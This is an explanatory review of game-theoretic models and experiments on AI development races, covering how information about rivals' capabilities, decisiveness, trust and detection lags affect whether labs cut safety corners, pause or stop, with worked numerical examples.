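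An agreement may also be easier to reach when capabilities are public. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the same model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes, provided every lab has signed up. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose the labs with capabilities of 1.7 and 1.3 pledge half the prize, and think that giving it away is 20% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity drops from 0.8 to 0.44, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk falls from 50% to 10%. Bova and colleagues found that firms often have more reason to join such a scheme once they know each other's capabilities.

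In this model, some lab always builds the AI, so nobody can stop, and each lab chooses its level of safety only once. Secrecy may do more harm when labs can watch each other and respond, as in the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where progress stays hidden for a while.

### Decisiveness

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but replaces the winner-takes-all rule with one that allows for luck. Its racers are two states building a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is here the mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.4, that chance is 60% if m is 1, 92% if m is 6, and nearly 100% if m is 20. As m rises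 without limit, the model approaches the winner-takes-all race.

If two labs know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.8, they take full precautions when decisiveness is 2.5 or less. Their safety level falls to 0.5 when decisiveness is 5 and to 0.25 when it is 10, because cutting corners then does more to raise a lab's chance of winning. If decisiveness is 10 and one lab is a full unit ahead, the leader takes every precaution, while the laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.3 and has about a 5% chance of winning. The overall risk of disaster is then about 3%, compared with 75% for equally capable labs at the same decisiveness.

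Disclosure therefore makes rivals more careful if they turn out to be far apart and less careful if they turn out to be close. To see which effect is larger on average, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. As decisiveness falls, rivals who know they are level quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak labs that think they are behind, and these labs respond more slowly.

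The warning about too much information therefore applies only when the race is highly decisive, and even then it depends on the other parameters. With these values of µ and enmity, the extra danger from disclosure appears when m passes 6 and fades away as luck disappears entirely. In that winner-takes-all case, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49% whether capabilities are private or public. With a larger µ, disclosure would still add danger there.

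Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is difficult to measure how decisive the AI race is. They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an old one. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and in 1944 it spent 0.4% of GDP on the project. Fear of a German bomb also encouraged this spending, so the example does not show how much of the increase came from decisiveness.

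The paper also gives historical examples of disclosure. In October 1957 the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik. The United States, which was close behind, gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but the paper uses them to illustrate it rather than to test it. The South African case is weak because the superpowers that opposed the programme already had far more nuclear weapons and had no reason to race South Africa.

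The model assumes that decisiveness is common knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing this, since a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. In their equations, if labs A and B are level, enmity is 0.8, and A thinks decisiveness (m) is only 2.5, both labs would take full precautions if A believed that B agreed. But if A thinks B believes that m is 10, and that B expects A to believe this too, A expects B to choose a safety level of 0.25. A's best reply is a safety level of about 0.61, which means accepting a 39% chance of disaster if it wins, even though A thinks both labs could have been perfectly safe. Hype about how close the labs are to a breakthrough could do damage in this way even if no lab's leaders believed it.

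### Would a lab pause if it might lose anyway?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Their players are two states that might build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and can still win, so pausing does not mean giving up the technology.

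Catastrophe costs both states C, measured against a safe win worth 1. Uncertainty about who would win is σ, which is simply 1 divided by decisiveness. If the two states are level and one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% of the time when σ is 0.2. Greater uncertainty makes racing less tempting and pausing alone less costly. If losing is worth nothing, the formulas give these results for level states:

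| Uncertainty | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one state always wins. If catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states would both pause when σ is 0.2, without needing to trust each other. When σ is 0.1, they would be in a stag hunt, where pausing is the better choice for each state only if it expects the other to pause too.

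In this model, revealing a gap can make things worse. Suppose C is 2, σ is 0.1 and one state is 0.2 ahead. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would have a 12% chance of winning if both paused and a 38% chance if it raced alone, so it races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Two evenly matched states with the same C could both pause and reduce that chance to zero, though they might also both race and face a 15% chance. This partly reverses the result of the other two models, in which a large enough gap makes the race safer. A laggard with a reasonable chance of catching up can still be dangerous.

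### Laggards who don't know they are behind

A laggard might also leave the race. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) studied a contest in which each of two competitors must finish two stages of research to win a prize. They choose how much effort to put in over time, and the first stage may turn out to be impossible. News that a rival has finished the first stage encourages the laggard by showing that the stage is possible, but also discourages it by showing that it is behind.

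Suppose full effort costs 1 a year and the final prize is worth 3. At full effort, a lab makes the first-stage breakthrough at an average rate of two a year and the second-stage breakthrough at an average rate of one every two years. Both labs discount the future at 20% a year and know that the project is possible. A lab still on the first stage gives up at once if it learns that its rival has finished that stage, because each 1 it then spends brings back only 0.83 on average. If it hears nothing, it keeps going until it thinks there is a 72% chance that its rival is ahead, which takes about eight and a half months.

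So secrecy about a lead can keep a laggard in a race that it would otherwise leave, but only if the prize is fairly small. With a prize above 3.2, the same laggard would stay in to the end even after learning of the lead, and if it had been losing faith in the project, the news would revive its efforts. Decision-makers who think advanced AI is worth almost any expense are probably in this position, so telling them that a rival has pulled ahead is unlikely to make them give up.

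Public information can also discourage both labs when neither has made progress. A lab that sees that its rival has also had no breakthrough loses faith in the project faster than a lab that sees only its own failures. Bimpikis and colleagues treat this as a problem because they were looking for ways to get an innovation finished, but it could be an advantage to someone who wanted to slow a race. However, their model has no disasters, and a lab that puts in less effort is not necessarily more careful.

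### Telling each rival privately

These models all either compare public information with ignorance of the rival's progress or assume that the gap is public. *Information Disclosure in Contests* (Chen, 2019) comes closer to comparing mutual with common knowledge. Two players compete for a prize by putting in effort that neither can recover, and the one who puts in more wins. Each player's valuation of the prize is either high or low, and she knows only her own. An organiser can give each player a private hint about the other's valuation or make one announcement to both.

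Private hints that are informative but imperfect always reduce total effort compared with saying nothing, whereas a public announcement can increase it. In one of Chen's examples, the prize is worth 2 or 1 to each player with equal probability, and total effort without any disclosure is 1.25. The organiser then announces "h" whenever the valuations match and half the time when they differ. Each player who hears "h" thinks it two-thirds likely that the other values the prize the same as she does, and knows that the other thinks so too. Total effort rises to 1.44. Chen's explanation is that an announcement is common knowledge and helps the players coordinate, which can make competition fiercer or gentler.

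This is evidence that how rivals learn something can matter as well as what they learn. But the private hints in the model are independent and often wrong, so they do not give the players mutual knowledge. If the hints were perfect, the players would have common knowledge, because the organiser tells both of them in advance how the hints work.

### Level labs that misread each other

The missing case is one in which both labs know they are level but are wrong about what the other believes. Roussel and colleagues expect beliefs about the other side's beliefs to affect whether states pause, but left this for later work. The table below uses their formulas to illustrate what might happen, and is not a result from the paper. It assumes two level labs, with C at 2, σ at 0.1 and losing worth nothing. A lab in this position should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will.

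| What each lab thinks the other believes | What it expects the other to do | What both labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are level" (common knowledge) | Pause or race | Both pause or both race | 0 or 15% |
| "I am ahead by 0.2" | Pause | Both pause | 0 |
| "I am behind by 0.2" | Race | Both race | 15% |

The labs' actual capabilities, and what the labs know about them, are the same in every row. If each lab believes that the other thinks itself ahead, each expects the other to feel secure enough to pause, so its own best reply is to pause. If each believes that the other thinks itself behind, each expects the other to be desperate, so it races. The last row describes the lab head in the opening example, who feared that her rival felt behind.

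The pattern is similar but weaker when labs choose from a sliding scale of safety, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. With m at 10 and enmity at 0.8, labs that have common knowledge that they are evenly matched choose a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If each thinks that the other believes itself 0.4 ahead, it expects the other to choose 0.50 and chooses 0.42 itself, which lowers the chance to 58%. If each thinks that the other believes itself 0.4 behind, the chance rises only to 76%, because evenly matched labs already choose so little safety that a mistake about the rival's beliefs can't lower it much.

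When the only choices are pausing and racing, the labs may never discover that they are wrong about each other's beliefs, because each sees its rival do what it expected. A public announcement that they are level would correct this mistake. If each lab had thought the other felt behind, the announcement would give them a chance to stop racing. But if each had thought the other felt ahead, it could start a race when both had been pausing.

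## Models of when rivals stop: detection and trust

In most of the race models so far, each lab makes one choice and never sees how its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study labs that can watch each other and react. Two labs advance their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A lab's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either lab is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both labs' profits. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) depends on the leading lab's progress and never falls as that lab advances. Once both labs have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

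### Why instant observation limits the race

Suppose a lab's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year. The hazard starts at 10% a year and doubles every two years. The numbers are invented, but the set-up is one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. If a lab develops for a little longer, it raises all its later profits at a rate of 50% a year but risks losing them all at the hazard rate. A lab whose rival has stopped should therefore stop when the hazard reaches 50% a year, which takes about 4.6 years.

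If both labs are still developing at that point, and each sees immediately when the other stops, they can reason backwards:

1. If lab A stops, lab B sees this and knows it is the only lab still developing. B would now lose more by going on than it would gain, so B stops too.
2. A can therefore end the race by stopping. If A carries on, the best it can hope for is that B's technology stands still, and even then the hazard would outweigh A's gain. So A stops.

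B reasons in the same way, and no equilibrium takes the technology beyond this point.

Both labs would do better to stop earlier, when the hazard reached 25% after 2.6 years, because each lab's profits grow by only 25% a year when they advance together. But if A stopped then, B would carry on alone for another two years. The limit also moves further out when profits depend more on who is ahead. In another of the paper's examples, two labs compete for shares of a prize. They stop after about 1.0 units of time if they always split it equally, but the limit can rise to 3.5 if the lab that is ahead gets a larger share.

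Fudenberg and Koh assume it is common knowledge that both labs are rational. With two labs, the limit requires only that each lab is rational, knows that the other is, and knows that the other will see it stop. With three labs, lab A stops only if it expects B to stop next, and B would stop only if it expected C to follow. So A has to know that B knows that C is rational. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of labs, but it requires another level of knowledge for each extra lab.

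### When news of a stop is slow

Suppose a lab learns that its rival has stopped only after a random detection lag. The news is always accurate, but a lab that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

In the paper's main example, the profit effects are the same as above, the labs discount the future at 10% a year, and the hazard is a constant 100% a year. This hazard gives a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so two labs that saw each other's actions instantly would stop at once. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each lab, while racing forever is worth 1.18 years. Stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.74 years, because the danger continues and the stopped lab's profits shrink.

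The payoff to a lab that stops first falls in between, depending on how soon its rival notices. If the lag averages more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than the 1.18 from racing forever. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, even though both labs would get more than eight times as much by stopping together. An agreed joint stop also remains an equilibrium.

The threshold lag of fifteen years falls to seven if the hazard is 60%, and to five if the hazard is 100% but the labs discount the future at 30% a year. All three are far longer than the ordinary delay of some months in noticing a rival's decision, so with profits like these, that delay would not keep two rational labs racing forever.

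Even a lag short enough to rule out endless racing could make the labs race for too long. Each lab would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps whatever lead it built up before it noticed that the first had stopped. Both may therefore keep racing for a while, hoping the other will stop first. A shorter lag makes this lead smaller, while delay hurts both labs as much as ever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions on profits and risk, the labs overshoot the limit by an average amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

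### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

The paper then allows for a chance, small or large, that a lab is of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, meaning that it stops when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh call the other type "crazy", but a lab that thought the danger was slight would behave the same way.

The labs can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. If the average lag is four years in the example above, the paper's formulas give three zones:

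- If trust is below 7%, neither lab ever stops in any equilibrium.
- If trust is between 7% and 30%, both an immediate joint stop and endless racing are equilibria.
- If trust is above 30%, a lab would sooner stop first than join an endless race, so endless racing can't be the certain outcome. If each lab is 80% sure of the other, the chance that two rational labs race forever is at most about 1%.

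These trust levels are low because a joint stop is worth much more than a race. With a hazard of 60% and a one-year lag, a lab needs about 25% trust to stop first, compared with 11% when the hazard is 100%.

Faster detection does not help at every level of trust. Suppose each lab thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational. The table shows what three plans are worth to a rational lab. The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops now as agreed, and the third assumes that it races until it hears that this lab has stopped.

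| Average lag | Stop now as agreed | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

The first column does not depend on the lag. A lab that stops as agreed has an 8.3% chance of getting 10 and a 91.7% chance of getting 0.74.

With a four-year lag, waiting for confirmation is dangerous because a lab might race for years beside a rival that had already stopped, so each lab does better to keep the agreement. With a one-year lag, the danger is small enough that waiting is the better plan. Both labs would then wait for confirmation instead of stopping as agreed. Neither would stop first, because the payoff from doing so is lower than the 1.18 from racing forever, so both labs race forever in every equilibrium.

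With a three-month lag, a rational rival will soon follow a lab that stops first, and stopping first beats racing. At this level of trust, the agreed stop fails if the average lag is under about 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if the lag is under about 6.7 months.

Fast detection can make stopping possible again, but stopping is then less certain than it was before. With a three-month lag and 8.3% trust, the probability that two rational labs race forever could still be as high as 56%. Instant detection would lower this limit only to 30%, while raising trust to 50% and keeping the three-month lag would lower it to less than 1%. If trust is below 4.7%, no speed of detection is enough to restore stopping. In this example, persuading a rival that you would respond if it stopped helps more than letting it observe you sooner.

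A lab may not believe a rival that says it is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. A lab with no intention of stopping could say the same.

The model assumes that the level of trust is common knowledge, which hides a difference between the two ways of stopping. Suppose lab A trusts lab B but thinks that B doesn't trust A. An agreed stop then fails, because A expects B to wait for confirmation. But A can still stop first, and once B hears that A has stopped, a rational B will stop too, whatever it thought of A before, because B is now the only lab still creating the danger. Stopping first therefore requires A to trust B, while an agreed stop also requires A to believe that B trusts A.

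### Labs that can slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models labs that can slow down without stopping and can speed up again, as real labs can. A lab's full speed is 1, and a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a lower fixed speed, g. There is a hazard only while the leading lab's capability is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

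In the paper's model, α is the effect of a lab's own progress on its profits, and β is the effect of its rival's progress. Labs can only race when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), can only pace when it is above (1 − g)α, and can do either in between. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They assume that the hazard is constant above the threshold. If it varies, the paper uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

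The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. If both labs race, each advances faster by 0.5. Each lab's own progress then raises its profit growth by 1, and its rival's progress lowers it by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, the gain outweighs the danger, and either lab would abandon pacing.

The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival never slows down. By pacing for a while, the leader gives up 1 in profit growth but avoids the hazard. If the hazard is above 1, pacing is worthwhile even without reciprocation, so it can't be an equilibrium for both labs to always race. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

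In this middle region, a leader's decision depends on what it expects to happen when its rival catches up. One of the paper's examples uses a slightly different hazard, which rises steadily above the threshold. A leader that expects its rival to race forever gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up, so it races. With the same lead and the same danger, a leader that expects its rival to start pacing once it catches up slows down, and both labs end up pacing.

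Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because the labs give up less by keeping to the threshold. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

### How long can a lab hide its progress?

In the analysis so far, each lab can see the other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. Until its release, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. A lab can therefore speed up for a time L before its rival finds out. The agreement to pace rests on each lab's threat to race from then on if it sees that the other has sped up.

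Comparing the value of pacing, P(0), with the value of cheating, B(L), gives the longest lag at which this threat works. The comparison uses the same α, β and g, a discount rate of r = 3, and a constant hazard h above the threshold. Both values are per unit of current profit and are measured from the moment the cheater's first secretly accelerated model goes on sale.

1. If both labs pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no danger. Pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.
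2. For the first L units of time, the cheater's products advance at full speed while its rival's still advance at the agreed pace. The rival has now seen what happened, but its own faster models need time L to reach the market. The cheater's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After discounting and allowing for disaster, their value shrinks at a rate of 3 − 1.5 + h = 1.5 + h.
3. After that, both labs' products advance at full speed. The cheater's profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1, so their value shrinks at a rate of 2 + h.
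4. Write x for e^(−(1.5 + h)L), which is the size of the cheater's discounted, risk-adjusted profits when the second phase begins. Adding the two phases gives B(L) = (1 − x)/(1.5 + h) + x/(2 + h).
5. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives x = 0.8(1 − h)(2 + h). The longest lag is then −ln(x)/(1.5 + h).

With a hazard of 0.8, x is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.448, and the longest lag is 0.803/2.3, or about 0.35.

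| Hazard | x | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Lasting lead from cheating at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.832 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.448 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.232 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

If the hazard is below 0.5, cheating is worthwhile even when the rival sees it instantly, so pacing can't be sustained. If the hazard is 1 or more, pacing can survive any detection lag, because cheating is worth no more than 0.4 even against a rival that never reacts. Between 0.5 and 1, the lag the agreement can survive grows with the hazard.

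The lags are in abstract units of time, so they don't show how many months a lab could safely keep a model internal. If one unit is ten years, the labs discount the future at 30% a year, a hazard of 0.8 is 8% a year, and the longest lag is 3.5 years. More patient labs can tolerate longer lags. At a hazard of 0.8, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the longest lag from 0.35 to 0.82 units. A short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the lag is.

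Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's work). Disclosure could make close rivals more reckless in the static race models, but in their model it also shortens the time in which a rival can profit from breaking an agreement.

The assumption that internal models earn nothing and create no danger probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it is. A lab that used its hidden models to speed up its research could build a larger lead in the same time, and a hidden model might cause a disaster before anyone outside the lab knew it existed.

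### Seeing and being seen

*Racing to Ruin* uses one detection speed for both labs. But whether A should stop first depends on how soon B will see that A has stopped, while A's temptation to wait for confirmation depends on how soon A would see that B has stopped.

In the earlier example with 8.3% trust, suppose A is open and B is secretive. B would hear of A's stop after three months on average, while A would hear of B's after four years. Stopping first is worth 1.31 to A, more than racing, and a rational B will follow when it hears. A lab can therefore start a joint stop by making itself easy to observe, even if it can barely observe its rival. If B then also became more open, A would have more reason to wait for B to stop first.

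A lab also has to know that its rival can see it stop. Suppose A is certain that B is rational, and B would notice A's stop within a month, but A thinks B would need 20 years. A then values stopping first at 1.07 and keeps racing, because B has kept its good intelligence secret.

The same is true of hidden internal models. With a hazard of 0.8 and an actual lag of 0.2, the threat of a race is enough to sustain pacing. But if B thinks A would take 0.5 to notice, B values cheating at 0.41, slightly more than the 0.40 from pacing. If A merely suspects that B thinks this, A will expect B to cheat. The agreement may therefore fail even if each lab would notice cheating quickly, because one of them doesn't know how quickly the other would notice.

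*Cooperating against Catastrophe* avoids this problem by assuming a fixed lag. Everyone knows how long each model stays hidden, so a lab's progress becomes common knowledge on a known date. In *Racing to Ruin*, the lag is random and has no upper limit, so a lab that has stopped never knows whether its rival has noticed yet. A random lag with a known maximum falls between the two. Drew Fudenberg, Yuhta Ishii and Scott Kominers studied such lags in repeated games, where the same players meet many times. In their solution, as described in *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015), each player delays its response by the maximum lag, by which time everyone has received the news. For labs, a guarantee that every change of course would become known within, say, 60 days might therefore be more useful than a shorter average delay with no maximum.

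### Loosening the other assumptions

The conclusion that labs stop once development becomes dangerous enough assumes that the danger ends when they stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists afterwards because the technology already exists. A lab then bears the current hazard whether or not it stops, so only the increase in hazard gives it a reason to stop. It stops when its profit growth falls below the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the first example in this section, where the hazard doubles every two years, that figure never exceeds 35%, while profit growth is 50%, so the labs that would have stopped after 4.6 years never stop. If much of the danger from AI comes from models that already exist, the danger may no longer limit the race.

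The models in both papers have two players, as does the one by Roussel and colleagues, who leave a version with more players for later work. Trust is harder with more labs, because the danger remains if even one lab never stops. If a lab is 80% sure that each of four rivals would stop, and treats their decisions as independent, it is only 41% sure that all four would.

In both papers, the labs also agree about the hazard and know each other's payoffs. Suppose that in the pacing model lab A puts the hazard at 0.8 and lab B puts it at 0.4. B would race even if it were sure that A would pace. Now suppose both labs put the hazard at 0.8, but A suspects that B's estimate is 0.4. A may then race because of that suspicion, which a public finding about the danger could remove.

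*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause for 36 months when one is six months behind. If either secretly resumes development, monitoring produces a truthful public finding after a random time, and the other country can then restart. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and open racing is worth 1. A 32% chance of a finding in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

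In Gan's model, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later advances faster. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7. Cheating must therefore be detected faster as the pause continues, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could not begin at Gan's baseline cost, but it could if monitoring cost half as much.

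Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader overtaken this way still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts.

Greater danger helps to sustain pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but in Gan's model it can undermine an agreement. If open racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause makes a restart less dangerous, and after about six months the threat to restart the race is believable again.

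All three models assume that news about a rival is true. False news that A has stopped would lead a rational B to stop. If A is also rational, it will stop when it learns that it is the only lab still developing, so the mistake ends the race early. If A is the type that never stops, B gives up its position while A keeps developing. False news that a rival has sped up does more damage to an agreement to pace. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, one such report starts a race that never ends, because each lab has threatened to race after any breach. At a hazard of 1 or more, the report does no harm because both labs can keep pacing whatever they hear.

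## Experiments, surveys and simulated races

Most of the models so far assume that labs follow chains of beliefs about beliefs to their logical conclusion. Experiments can show whether people do this, and whether a public announcement affects them more than private messages with the same content. Surveys have occasionally covered what rivals think of each other, but there is much less evidence of this kind.

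### Public and private readings

In theory, players with slightly inaccurate private readings sometimes abandon joint restraint in situations where players with a public reading could maintain it. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared private and public readings in the laboratory and found "only small differences in behavior".

The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of 15, the students chose repeatedly between two options. Option A gave a fixed number of points. Option B gave Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer players had to choose B. The game imitates an attack on a currency, in which speculators profit only if enough of them sell. It is also a 15-player stag hunt, in which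 choosing B corresponds to restraint in an AI race.

In 13 sessions, every student saw Y, which could range from 10 to 90. In the other 12, each student saw only a private reading within 10 points of Y. Each student made 160 choices, with feedback after every ten, and earned about €14 to €22. The table shows the average value of Y at which groups began to succeed with B.

| Safe payment from A | Players B needs when Y is 50 | Predicted, private readings | Observed, private readings | Observed, public Y |
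|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

After allowing for other differences between sessions, Heinemann and colleagues found that public information lowered this threshold by 2.45 points, which lets B succeed for about 3% more of the possible values of Y. When Y is public, the threshold can in theory be anywhere from the safe payment up to about 75, but no group came close to the top of that range. Publishing Y could in theory have made players give up on B because each expected the others to, but it did not.

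Private readings also did less harm than predicted. When the safe payment was 50, groups succeeded with B at values 8 to 11 points below the predicted threshold. In the second row, groups with private readings began to succeed when Y was about 44, at which point everyone knew that B could beat A. But a student whose own reading was 44 could not rule out that someone else had a reading of 24 and did not know this. These groups therefore succeeded with little more than mutual knowledge that B could beat A.

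Experience mattered more than publication. Some groups first played with a safe payment of 50 and learned to succeed with B at values only slightly above it. When the payment then fell to 20, their threshold was about 5 points lower than that of groups that had started at 20. One explanation in the working paper is that their members had learned to trust each other to coordinate. If labs are similar, a successful modest joint slowdown could help them coordinate the next one more than a published test score would.

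The number of players also affects coordination. The working paper describes earlier experiments by John Van Huyck and colleagues, in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even under unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after coordinating well in an easier version of the game. The handful of companies at the frontier form a group between these two sizes.

Heinemann and colleagues call their public condition "common information" rather than common knowledge because earlier experiments suggest that people do not reason through more than about three levels of belief. Their experiment therefore compares public with private information. Players given private information are less sure of the facts as well as of each other.

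### Messengers and loudspeakers

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) came closer to isolating common knowledge by keeping the facts the same and changing only what people knew about each other's knowledge. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes an experiment in which each participant plays a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which are worth making only if a butcher makes hot dogs. A messenger tells the baker the day's price. When participants had no information about what the butcher knew, only about 10% made buns.

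Other participants had mutual knowledge of the price and knew that they had it. In the most elaborate version, the baker knew that the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew this. Just under half of the participants with mutual knowledge made buns. A final group heard the price from a public loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) review this and similar work in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* and conclude that people are far more likely to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that give only a few levels of knowledge.

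Participants therefore behaved differently from the players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, who never coordinate, however many messages arrive. Almost half took the risk after one or two levels, but a loudspeaker announcement worked better than another message. If lab leaders behave similarly, an evaluator who briefs two labs privately and tells each about the other's briefing would remove some of the doubt between them, but a joint announcement would remove more.

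### Coffee before nine

In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet designed a game in which players can have several levels of mutual knowledge but never common knowledge. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to her office.

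Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot tell whether her colleague arrived at 8:40 or 9:00, so the office looks safer. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time for coffee, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and so chosen the office. Someone who arrives at 8:30 has the same worry, because her colleague may have arrived at 8:40, and so on back to 8:10. The only plan that guarantees they never miss each other is for both to go to the office every day.

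Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each a $10 bonus that they could lose over ten rounds. After each choice, players said how certain they were that their partner had made the same choice. For a player who was very certain, meeting in the canteen cost 1 cent, both going to the office cost 2 cents, and a mismatch cost $9.21.

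Two players who always went to the office could each have kept $9.80, but the average player kept $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished the ten rounds with any of the bonus left. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When either player arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. Players did not learn to go to the office every day, even after heavy losses.

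The other 122 participants were students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played 30 rounds for imaginary money. Eighty of them were taking a course on AI and multi-agent systems, which had already covered how people reason about each other. They did somewhat better than the online players but made the same mistake.

When asked afterwards about an arrival at 8:10, 89% of participants said it would be common knowledge that both colleagues were in time. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. Participants were also asked what time the pair could have agreed on in advance as safe for the canteen, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. The everyday sense of the phrase can't explain that result.

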